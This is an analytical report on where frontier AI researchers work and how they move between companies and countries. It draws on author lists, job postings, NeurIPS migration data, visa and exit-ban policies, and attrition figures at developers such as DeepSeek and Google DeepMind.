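The table's largest gap is that some leading companies publish no list of contributors. The only closed models it includes are o1 and Gemini 2.5, both more than a year old by late 2026. The missing lists also skew the sample towards companies that release their models openly, which tend to have less money and fewer staff than the American leaders. The table therefore probably understates how many people a typical frontier developer now assigns to a new model.

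### Why signing every paper does not make someone indispensable

The 31 people in the Key Team have worked on everything, but DeepSeek does not necessarily depend on them. An author list records who took part, and long service is enough to get someone onto every list. The group would include an employee who joined in 2023 and did routine work on each model, but not an engineer who joined in late 2024, even if R1 had depended on them.

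DeepSeek listed 18 people as core contributors to R1, its most famous model, so at least 13 of the Key Team's 31 members were not core contributors to it. Some of the 31 may not be researchers or engineers, since by September 2026 DeepSeek listed two of them under business and compliance.

Zegart and Johnston find that the Key Team has a stronger academic record than the other authors. Its members had a median of 501 citations, compared with 249 for everyone they could trace. This suggests experience, but some of the difference may come from signing DeepSeek's papers, because each widely cited paper adds to the citation count of everyone who signed it. By the 2026 update, the median for all authors had risen to 681. The Hoover Institution attributes part of that rise to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

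The citation figures also depend on matching names to academic profiles, which is error-prone when many people share a name. Three names appear twice on the research and engineering list for V4.1-Flash, presumably because they belong to different people. Zegart and Johnston's data list some DeepSeek authors as currently working at a children's hospital and other medical institutions in the United States, apparently because they were confused with people who share their names. Even accurate citation counts would measure how well other academics know someone's papers, and an engineer who can rescue a failing training run may never have published anything alone.

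A list of contributors doesn't show whether a colleague could have replaced someone who did vital work on every model. Several of V3's 148 research and engineering staff may have the same skills, or one of them may be the only person who understands some part of the system.

The Key Team's own history is better evidence. V4's list marks three of the original 31 as departed and omits a fourth, and none of the four is on the list for V4.1-Flash. These four had signed every paper DeepSeek published in its first year of publishing papers, but they at least were not indispensable. DeepSeek still completed V4.1-Flash, and reported that after pre-training it was about as capable as the larger version of V4, with a third of the parameters. The departures may have slowed the company down. V4 was months late, although ChinaTalk attributes most of the delay to a move to Chinese-made chips, internal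 disagreements and a failed training run.

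## Where frontier AI researchers work

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of where frontier developers' staff work, because staff counts and author lists seldom include locations. Most of the American jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most of the Chinese ones are in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. London is probably the largest centre outside those two countries, though job advertisements tend to understate its size.

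### Openings at American and Chinese developers

In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, written for Epoch AI, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) analysed the openings in June 2026 at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Of the postings that gave a location, 93 per cent listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and 63 per cent listed Beijing. The sample leaves out Tencent and Huawei, which also train large models and are headquartered in Shenzhen, so the three cities' share of all such jobs in China is probably lower.

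Wu and colleagues report that about 85 per cent of job postings at four American-owned developers are in San Francisco. They do not specify whether that is a share of all openings or only of those in the United States. Mid-2026 counts by TrueUp, which tracks jobs at technology companies, suggest an answer.

| Developer | Openings | In the United States | Listing the Bay Area | Other places listed |
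|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 716 | 562 (78%) | 507 (71%) | New York 10%, Seattle 10%, remote 7% |
| Anthropic | 366 | 284 (78%) | 261 (71%) | New York 51%, Seattle 28%, London 12% |
| xAI | 225 | 196 (87%) | 61 (27%) | Remote 29%, Austin 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 31 (63%) | 28 (57%) | London 27%, New York 16% |
| All four | 1,356 | 1,073 (79%) | 857 (63%) | |

The Bay Area is listed in 80 per cent of American openings but only 63 per cent of all openings. The 85 per cent figure is therefore probably a share of American jobs, with "San Francisco" meaning the whole Bay Area.

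The comparison with China is less fair than it looks, because the Chinese figures include jobs abroad and the American figures do not. MiniMax, for example, had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in cities including London and Mexico City. If jobs abroad are counted for both countries, the Bay Area appears in 63 per cent of the American developers' openings and Beijing in 63 per cent of the Chinese developers' openings. Nearly all the Chinese developers' other jobs are in two more cities, while the American developers' other jobs are spread across several countries.

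However, many of those scattered jobs are in sales. Denain and Hutcheson found in March 2026 that 48 per cent of Anthropic's sales openings and 45 per cent of OpenAI's were outside the United States. Given the number of sales jobs each company was advertising, sales would account for about two-thirds of Anthropic's foreign openings and three-fifths of OpenAI's. Research jobs are probably more concentrated in the Bay Area than jobs in general, so the true share for researchers may be closer to 85 per cent than to 63.

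Postings that list several cities add more uncertainty. Anthropic's 366 openings name the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and London a total of 596 times, according to TrueUp. Some of the jobs counted towards the Bay Area's 71 per cent will go to people in New York.

### Google DeepMind and London

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a developer whose openings are a poor guide to where its staff work. It had only 49 of the four developers' 1,356 openings, or less than 4 per cent, although according to TrueUp it has 7,000 employees, nearly as many as OpenAI. A total based on openings therefore gives little weight to the developer with the largest base outside the United States.

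Estimates of DeepMind's UK staff differ by a factor of two. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* gives a figure of around 2,000, while Fortune (2026) reported that a bid for union recognition would cover around 1,000 people tied to the company's London office. The union figure may be lower because it excludes staff the union would not represent.

Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* is consistent with the lower number. It puts 1,026 employees, or 26 per cent of DeepMind's staff, in northern Europe, which includes Britain, compared with 56 per cent in North America and 8 per cent in western Europe. Revelio's figures for single companies can be badly wrong, as they were for OpenAI's legal entity. But if these are even roughly right, less than 56 per cent of DeepMind's staff are in the Bay Area, because the company also has people in New York, Toronto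 and Montreal.

Weighting each developer's Bay Area share by its number of employees instead of openings gives a combined share of a little under 60 per cent for the four. Like the 63 per cent figure, this covers every kind of job.

OpenAI's research is far less international. The company had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced plans to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* places 75 per cent of OpenAI's staff in North America and 7 per cent in northern Europe. Its estimate of about 9,900 staff is well above others, but the North American share is close to the 78 per cent of OpenAI's job openings that are in the United States.

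### The wider AI workforce is more spread out

Online profiles have the advantage of covering people who already have jobs, but most studies that use them count a much wider group than frontier AI researchers. Interface used profiles from September 2025 to locate the AI researchers and engineers who make up its top tier. San Francisco had 3.34 of them per 1,000 inhabitants, Seattle 2.81 and Amsterdam 2.46. Germany had more than 17,000, including just over 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin.

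Few of the 17,000 can be working on frontier models, since none of the leading developers is German. They are also much less geographically concentrated than the staff of frontier developers, with only about a third in Munich and Berlin combined.

Like Interface's other counts, this one omits China for lack of online profiles, so it leaves out all three cities that dominate Chinese job postings. Interface cites other estimates that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 technology workers.

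San Francisco stands out less when broader groups of workers are counted. Bengaluru has more than 207,000 people with AI skills of any kind, over twice as many as any American city, according to Interface. The property company CBRE estimates that New York had 394,300 technology workers in 2025 and the Bay Area 375,730 (Estrada, 2026, *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years*). The Bay Area lost 23,900 of these workers between 2022 and 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fastest. It still had more AI specialists than any other area in CBRE's study of the United States and Canada.

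### Measuring concentration

A single number can summarise how concentrated a workforce is. Economists often use the sum of squared shares, which here means squaring each city's share of the jobs and adding up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if all the jobs are in one city, and 1/n if they are spread evenly over n cities. It is also the chance that two jobs drawn at random (the same job can be drawn twice) are in the same city.

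For the American developers, a share of 85 per cent contributes 0.85², or 0.72, to H. The other 15 per cent adds almost nothing if those jobs are scattered over many cities, and 0.02 if they are all in one. H is therefore between 0.72 and 0.75, about the same as if the jobs were spread evenly over 1.4 cities.

The Chinese figure is less exact. If every posting lists only one city, Beijing has 63 per cent of the jobs, which contributes 0.40 to H. Hangzhou and Shanghai share another 30 per cent, which adds 0.05 if they split it evenly and 0.09 if one of them has nearly all of it. H is therefore about 0.44 to 0.49.

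But some postings list two or more cities, which lowers Beijing's real share. If a fifth of the Beijing postings also listed one of the other two hubs, and each of those jobs were split equally between the two cities, Beijing's share would be about 57 per cent and H would be about 0.39. A reasonable range for H is 0.4 to 0.5, equivalent to an even spread over two to two and a half cities.

These results suggest that frontier AI work is considerably more concentrated in the United States than in China, but only if the American developers' jobs abroad are left out. If those jobs are included, the Bay Area has 63 per cent of the developers' openings and their H is only a little over 0.4, about the same as the Chinese figure. The higher value is probably the better guide to where their researchers in the United States work, but it leaves out London.

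H also depends on where the boundaries are. The calculation groups Palo Alto and San Francisco together as the Bay Area but counts Hangzhou and Shanghai separately, although they are less than 200 kilometres apart. Merging Hangzhou and Shanghai would raise the Chinese figure to 0.49 even if they had equal shares.

A more important limitation is that H does not account for employers. China has three hubs partly because different companies chose different cities. Alibaba and DeepSeek are headquartered in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai, and the other three in Beijing. Each company could be as concentrated as an American one even though the group as a whole is not. H also does not distinguish a city with one large developer from a city with ten small ones, and it does not measure how many people work there or how hard they would be to replace.

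### Why the work clusters, and what spreads it out

Employers and workers both benefit from being near many others in the same field. A company that needs a reinforcement learning expert can hire one from a nearby company without relocating them, and a researcher can risk joining a start-up because there are other local jobs if it fails. California law makes changing employers easier by voiding most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

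Universities supply new researchers, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers want to be near the leading universities of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province that contains Hangzhou. OpenAI gave a similar reason for expanding in London, where its research chief praised the UK's talent, universities and scientific institutions, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026). OpenAI had an incentive to praise a country where it was about to expand, but its explanation is plausible, especially since DeepMind already had many researchers there.

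A city needs investors as well as specialists to produce a leading AI developer, because training a frontier model is expensive. Amsterdam has nearly three-quarters as many AI researchers and engineers per inhabitant as San Francisco, but it has produced none of the leading developers. Interface notes that Dutch venture capital is below the European average and goes mostly to young companies rather than those trying to grow large. London has done better at attracting money. Nolan reports that Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that a former DeepMind researcher founded there, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

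The need to pass on tacit knowledge also favours working close together. Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world* says that most staff live in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly, while some live further away and come in for one week a month. The company evidently thinks even its remote staff need regular time with their colleagues.

Other factors spread the work across more places. Chinese provinces compete to have their own leading AI company and subsidise local firms, which Wu and colleagues give as one reason China has several hubs. Foreign offices let a developer hire people who cannot get a visa or do not want to move. Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity* lists ten places where the company recruits: London, the Bay Area, New York, Cambridge in Massachusetts, Toronto, Montreal, Paris, Zurich, Tokyo and Bangalore. The company also opened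 a research lab in Singapore in November 2025.

Remote work has spread the jobs only to a limited extent. According to TrueUp, xAI lists 29 per cent of its openings as remote and OpenAI lists 7 per cent.

### People, computers and head offices

The people who train AI models often work far from the data centres where the training runs. xAI advertises for data-centre technicians in Tennessee and Mississippi, and for software engineers in Palo Alto. DeepSeek has advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, which is outside China's three AI hubs.

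Such jobs can distort a count of where researchers work, because a technician who maintains cooling equipment counts as much as someone who designs a training run. These jobs may explain why so few of xAI's openings are in the Bay Area. Without xAI, the Bay Area's share of the American openings in the table rises from 80 to 91 per cent.

A company's legal home also doesn't reliably indicate where its researchers work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco. OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin but is expanding its research in London, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026).

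DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, a Californian company. Its London researchers are part of the British workforce if counted by workplace and the American workforce if counted by ownership. Which count is appropriate depends on the question, since they live under British law and could take a job with another British employer, but their budget and computers depend on Google.

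### Does clustering make the workforce fragile?

Clustering exposes many people to the same events. An earthquake, an epidemic or a steep rise in housing costs in the Bay Area, or a change in California law, would affect most of the American staff of several competing developers at once.

But clustering also helps to keep skilled people in the field. When a developer shrinks, fails or becomes an unpleasant place to work, its staff can move to a rival in the same city. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Zeki's data in Nolan's article. In a city with only one developer, some of them might have taken jobs outside AI rather than relocate.

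Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different kinds of trouble. Nearby rivals are a good safeguard when one company is struggling, but a poor one in a regional crisis, when they are struggling too. In that case, the number of skilled people who live elsewhere is what matters. London, New York and the Chinese hubs have some, although a Chinese developer's staff would be of little direct help to an American company.

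In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49 per cent of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6 per cent, while Mistral and Anthropic gained the most. European specialists now depend much less on DeepMind, which probably makes their skills safer, even if they all still work in the same few cities.

Spreading researchers across offices can also create weak points. OpenAI's research chief said the London team would "own key components" of the company's frontier research, City AM reported. If only the staff of one small office understand a component, a problem there could delay work across the company. An extra office makes a developer more resilient only if its staff can do the same work as people elsewhere.

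A disaster would destroy the know-how of frontier AI research only if it took a large share of the researchers out of the field for good, so closing their offices would not be enough. The pandemic closed offices across the Bay Area for much of 2020 and 2021, but OpenAI released GPT-3 and its first Codex model in those years. Its researchers could work from home because they were already using distant computers over a network. A disaster that destroyed homes as well as offices would be worse, and might delay several developers for months.

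## Where researchers come from and how they move between countries

A country that loses AI researchers can train new ones or recruit them from abroad. The United States has long depended on recruitment. About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in another country, most often China. China produces more leading AI researchers than any other country, and a growing majority of them stay there to work. Movement between countries therefore affects how well each could rebuild its workforce after a loss, and spreads know-how.

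### Following the authors of one conference

Studies of migration in AI mostly start from people who publish scientific papers, because immigration records do not identify who has AI skills. The best known is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, launched in 2020. Its sample comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), perhaps the most prestigious conference in the field. For each author, the team looked up where they took their undergraduate degree, went to graduate school and were working.

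The tracker uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for country of origin. This usually works, because most people take a first degree at home, but someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American. The tracker therefore probably understates how many researchers in the United States come from abroad. MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged this problem in an earlier study of Chinese researchers, and used the location of a person's high school when it could find it.

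MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes these authors as "top-tier", meaning roughly the best 20 per cent. That figure comes from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6 per cent in 2019 and 25.6 per cent in 2022. The rate is a share of the papers submitted to one conference, not of the world's AI researchers.

"Top-tier" also covers many people. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Economist examined a random sample of 600 of those papers in March 2026 and found almost 4,000 authors. At that rate, the whole conference had up to 35,000 authors, far more than the 20,900 research and engineering staff Zeki counted at ten companies. Many of these authors are students or professors who have never worked on a frontier model, so the tracker is a guide to where research talent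 comes from and goes, but only an indirect guide to who trains frontier models.

### China overtakes the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) compare the two rounds of MacroPolo's tracker in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2019, 59 per cent of the tracked authors worked at American institutions and 11 per cent at Chinese ones. By 2022, the American share fell to 42 per cent and the Chinese share rose to 28 per cent. The Economist then applied MacroPolo's method to its sample from 2025 and found that 37 per cent of authors worked at Chinese organisations and 32 per cent at American ones.

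| Conference | Papers accepted | Authors working in the US | Authors working in China | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those graduates working in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 59% | 11% | 29% | 37% | MacroPolo; Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 42% | 28% | 47% | 58% | MacroPolo; Sheehan and Zhuang; The Economist |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 32% | 37% | About 50% | 68% | The Economist; KrASIA |

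China's five-point lead in 2025 could be partly luck. Co-authors often work in the same country, so a sample of 4,000 authors from 600 papers gives a less precise estimate than 4,000 authors picked independently. The margin of error on the gap would be less than three points if the authors were independent, and nearly seven if each paper's authors all worked in one country. The lead is probably real, though, because AI World, a project affiliated with a European think tank, analysed every accepted paper instead of a sample and also found that China had become the largest contributor.

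The conference accepted almost four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the American share of authors could fall without fewer people doing this research in the United States. Multiplying each country's share of authors by the number of papers gives a rough measure of output. By that measure, output from American institutions doubled, from the equivalent of about 840 papers in 2019 to 1,690 in 2025, while output from Chinese institutions grew twelvefold, from about 160 to 1,960.

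The number of Chinese researchers in the United States has probably grown too. In 2025 about 35 per cent of the conference's authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. This group fell from 16 per cent of all authors at the conference in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2025, but the conference grew so much that the group must have more than doubled in size.

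The biggest change is that Chinese graduates now tend to stay in China. In 2019, 56 per cent of the authors with a Chinese first degree worked or studied at American institutions. The Economist's figures imply that by 2025 about 22 per cent did. Those who leave for graduate school are also now more likely to go back. In 2019, 12 per cent of the Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad had returned to China, compared with 28 per cent in 2025.

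The trend extends beyond China. Nearly all the Indian authors in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but by 2022 one in five worked in India. Across all countries, the share of authors working outside their country of origin fell from 55 to 42 per cent in three years. Tension between the United States and China cannot explain the Indian figures, so growing opportunities at home must be part of the reason.

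China also has many more researchers still in training. The data company Digital Science told The Economist that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. It also said that students make up 47 per cent of China's researchers, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. Students cannot yet replace experienced engineers, but they could within a few years.

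### Most Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed

The tracker samples different people each time, so its shares do not show what happened to any particular group. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore went back to the 675 authors in the 2019 sample. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

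With only 100 people, chance could have moved the result by several points. A standard way to estimate the range is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who stayed (0.87), n is the number of people (100), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. This gives a range of about 79 to 92 per cent. The same formula gives about 6 to 17 per cent for the share who went to China. Even at the low end of the first range, nearly four in five would have stayed through a pandemic, visa delays and years of political tension.

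Thirteen departures out of 100 over six years is a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, around 90 per cent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States have historically stayed long term, so the AI researchers in their sample stayed at a similar rate to earlier generations.

An older study by CSET found a similar pattern among more senior people. It used paper counts, citations and a measure combining the two to identify 217 leading AI researchers who had published from American institutions between 2010 and 2021. About 70 per cent were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China and 14 from India. In September 2022, 87 per cent of all the foreign researchers were still affiliated with an American institution. The match with the Carnegie figure is a coincidence, since CSET did not follow people from a fixed date, and most of its researchers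 were late in their careers or retired. Such people have less reason to move than students finishing a doctorate.

Neither study isolates the staff of frontier developers. Of the 87 people who stayed in the Carnegie sample, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. More than half of the 41 worked at seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft but also Apple and Tesla.

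Better evidence on frontier developers comes from lists of their staff. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. When Meta set up its "superintelligence lab" in mid-2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. The OpenAI figure probably understates the share among researchers, because the list includes marketing and design staff. Meta picked its recruits individually, so its figure may be too high for ordinary staff. A reasonable guess is that people from China make up between a sixth and a half of the researchers at American frontier developers.

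A stay rate gives every researcher equal weight, so it may not show how much know-how moves with a few people. Of the ten researchers in the Carnegie sample who went to China, two founded companies, one of which is now a frontier developer. Two others took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities, where they can train many more researchers. The American institutions they left still kept most of their colleagues.

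### Why DeepSeek's authors look so different

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 study of DeepSeek's authors found that 145 of the 271 people whose affiliations it could trace, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Zegart and Johnston found almost the same share, 111 of 201, in the original study a year earlier.

Most of the others had spent little time in the United States. In the original study, 49 authors had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for only one year. Nine had American affiliations for five years or more, and three of those nine still had one in 2025. The update found 80 authors with American ties, but it covered a much larger pool.

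These figures come from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scientific papers, and they could be wrong in either direction. Name mix-ups can credit an author with someone else's American career, and they also affect the citation counts. Someone who took a master's degree in California but published nothing there will appear never to have left China. Of the 356 authors in the update, 85 have no known affiliations. They may well be young people with few publications, but the catalogue doesn't show where they studied.

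Estimates of foreign experience also depend on how it is defined. According to the Hoover Institution, only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven of DeepSeek's papers had purely Chinese careers. Yet The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1 had a degree from outside China. The two groups overlap but are not the same, and a research visit or internship would count as a foreign affiliation without leading to a degree. Some of the 21 people with foreign ties may also have been confused with other researchers who have similar names. DeepSeek's staff therefore mostly trained in China, but some have research experience abroad.

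These figures are consistent with the finding that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers stayed in the United States. Carnegie tracked where people in the United States went, while Hoover looked at where people who worked for a Chinese company had been. If 1,000 people graduate in China and 300 leave for the United States, where 87 per cent of them remain and 10 per cent come back, a Chinese company could recruit from the 700 who never left and the 30 who returned. About 96 per cent of its potential recruits would then have no foreign experience.

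The share at DeepSeek is well below 96 per cent, so the company must have recruited unusually many people with foreign experience, unless short visits and errors in the catalogue explain the difference.

The same reasoning casts doubt on one of Hoover's conclusions. Hoover found that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as evidence that American institutions fail to keep the researchers they train. But anyone who stayed in the United States to work for Google or OpenAI could not have appeared on a DeepSeek paper. A study of OpenAI's Chinese-born staff would be just as misleading about the overall pattern, because it would find that nearly all of them had stayed in America.

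Hoover's other conclusion, that China can produce frontier researchers without sending them abroad, has much stronger support. DeepSeek built models close to the frontier with a workforce that included at least 145 people with no recorded foreign experience. An American ban on Chinese students would not have stopped those people from learning to do this work.

### Has movement to the United States fallen by 89 per cent?

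Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, states in its summary that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Lynch (2026) repeats both figures in *Inside the AI Index*, the institute's announcement, but does not say how many people they represent.

The figures measure how many people move over a period, not how many are already there, so they don't show that the United States has lost most of its researchers. The report puts the number of AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520 in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, which came second among the countries it covers.

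The summary describes people moving to the United States, but the national figures in the report are for net flow (arrivals minus departures). Net flow fell 92 per cent, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The 89 per cent figure probably comes from the same series, which would put the 2017 value at about 236.

Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. If 500 people arrive and 175 leave, the net gain is 325. If arrivals then fall by 60 per cent to 200 while departures hardly change, the net gain falls by 92 per cent to about 25. The true fall in arrivals was probably still large. The report's chart of American arrivals and departures goes up to about 600, and Stanford HAI says that both have been declining. If departures were no higher in 2025 than in 2022, arrivals must have fallen by about 300, at least half their peak level.

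The report does not make clear what the figure of 26.0 measures. Its appendix explains that the figures are 12-month moving averages, but not whether each underlying count covers a month or some other period. Every national figure for 2025 is a whole number divided by 12. Canada's −7.08, for example, is −85 divided by 12. Averaging 12 monthly head counts would produce this pattern. If the counts are monthly, the United States had a net gain of 312 researchers in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in 2022.

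A gain of 312 people is 0.14 per cent of the American total, and even the peak gain, in 2022, was less than 2 per cent. The fall in migration would therefore take many years to have much effect on the total, although it could matter sooner for young specialists, who are more likely to move.

The data also seem to leave out the most important route, from China to the United States. They cover 21 countries and exclude China. The 2025 net flows of all 21 add up to almost zero, a combined gain of four people a year on the monthly reading, as one would expect if the data included only moves between those countries, since each arrival in one is a departure from another. In that case, the American figure would not include a researcher who moved from Beijing to San Francisco.

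Much of the decline instead seems to involve India. Stanford HAI describes the American and Indian flows as near mirror images, because the United States has been the main destination for Indian researchers. On the monthly reading, India's net loss had shrunk to about 200 people a year by 2025, though it was still the largest of the 21 countries. Fewer Indians moving to the United States, or more returning home, would explain most of the American decline without any change in Chinese migration.

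The latest year's figures may also change. Zeki, which supplied the data, relies on public career records, and people often update these months after a move. Until they do, Zeki assumes they still live in the last country on record. Some people who moved in 2025 will therefore be missing from the count, and averaging over 12 months does not correct for this. The undercount could exaggerate the 80 per cent fall in the last year.

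A much broader count shows a milder slowdown. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) estimates that 315,000 people with AI skills moved between countries in 2025, 12 per cent fewer than the year before. Moves by people with doctorates in any subject fell by 19 per cent. BCG counts anyone with at least one skill from a list that includes data science and some older data-processing software, so most of these people could not train a frontier model. Still, a collapse in migration to the United States across the whole field should have appeared in this count. BCG found only that the country did not widen its lead in attracting AI workers, while it gained ground in attracting other skilled groups.

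### Company researchers are missing from the conference data

Studies based on papers can only follow people who publish, and companies publish less of their most important work than they used to. According to the AI Index, industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Over the same period, companies came to dominate model development. In 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI judged notable, while universities working alone produced one.

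The drop from 17 to six overstates how far companies have withdrawn, because the index separately counts papers that companies write with universities. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, while the index attributes only six to industry as a whole. Newer papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the 2024 list may still change. According to KrASIA, Google was the second most common affiliation at NeurIPS in 2025, behind Tsinghua University in Beijing.

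A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who spends three years on unpublished training methods will drop out of a conference sample without having moved or changed jobs. Chinese developers release more of their models openly and describe them in papers, and Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted. The Economist points out that both factors could inflate China's share at NeurIPS.

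The conference figures are therefore a better guide to the supply of new researchers than to the current staff of frontier developers. China's lead of 37 to 32 per cent at NeurIPS is good evidence that it trains and keeps more research talent than before, but weak evidence that more people in China than in the United States can train a frontier model. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, although model counts do not measure the number of people with that ability either.

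The gap also affects the Carnegie study. It followed people by name whether or not they kept publishing, so it is less likely to have lost those who joined a secretive company. But it started with people who published in 2019, so it excluded engineers who had never written a paper.

### Visas, suspicion and exit bans

The US and Chinese governments have both made it harder for researchers to move between the two countries. Sheehan and Zhuang trace the American obstacles to 2018, when actual and proposed limits on student visas left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Economist reports that Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it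 to document its researchers' ties to China.

In September 2025 the US government added another obstacle, a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. The fee was initially set to last 12 months. A frontier developer can afford it for a researcher it wants, but a university or small company often cannot. The government exempted people already in the country who were switching from a student visa, which is how many foreign researchers start their American careers. The fee therefore falls mostly on employers who recruit directly from abroad, while limits on student visas affect the larger group who would have come to study first.

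China has tried to attract researchers as well as keep them. Its Qiming Plan offers returning scientists salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. That salary is low compared with what American frontier developers pay, but some of the returning researchers who spoke to the magazine also mentioned interesting work and being near their families.

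Since early 2026 the Chinese government has also restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. This comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In September the authorities began telling specialists that the rules were being expanded. The spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now need Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and staff after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced it to undo.

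On 15 September 2026, China announced exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The rules apply to far more than AI, and it is too early to tell how often officials will use them against researchers.

Exit bans keep experienced people in China, but they could also discourage others from working there. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them. A Chinese researcher in California may likewise hesitate to take a job in Beijing if it could mean never being allowed to leave again. If so, the bans would reduce movement in both directions, and China would gain returning researchers' know-how more slowly.

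Tighter borders would leave each country more dependent on the people it already has and those it can train. China is better placed for this than it was in 2019, since more than two-thirds of its graduates in the NeurIPS sample now work in China. The United States has many experienced researchers, and few of them leave, but a sudden loss would be harder to replace if fewer foreign students came to train there.

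## What happens when AI researchers leave, and how fast others learn the work

Researchers often leave frontier developers, and their departures are a partial test of how much each developer depends on particular people. A developer that lost indispensable staff should stall, or at least fall behind. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all lost experienced researchers since 2023 but have kept releasing better models. However, most of the leavers whose next jobs are known went to other AI companies, so these cases are weaker evidence about what would happen if such people left the field altogether.

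### Google DeepMind's departures

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind gained about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one, according to Zeki's data in Nolan's article. Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons, including rivals' pay offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

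DeepMind's research and engineering staff was still growing, and its number of language model specialists probably was too. Nolan reports a "net loss" in that field because specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and only 15.6 per cent of joiners. But two people joined for every one who left, so for every 100 departures, about 19 specialists would have left and 31 arrived. The specialists who joined may have been less experienced than those who left.

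The ratio of arrivals to departures depends on how fast a company hires as well as on how many people leave. If R is the number of arrivals per departure and g is the staff's growth over a year, then departures as a share of staff at the start of the year are:

d = g / (R − 1)

The table applies this formula to Zeki's ratios and its average growth rates since 2022. It also includes retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). These figures are the shares of employees hired over the previous two years who were still at the company.

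| Company | Arrivals per departure | Average growth per year | Implied departures per year | Two-year retention, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | Unknown | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% | 78% |

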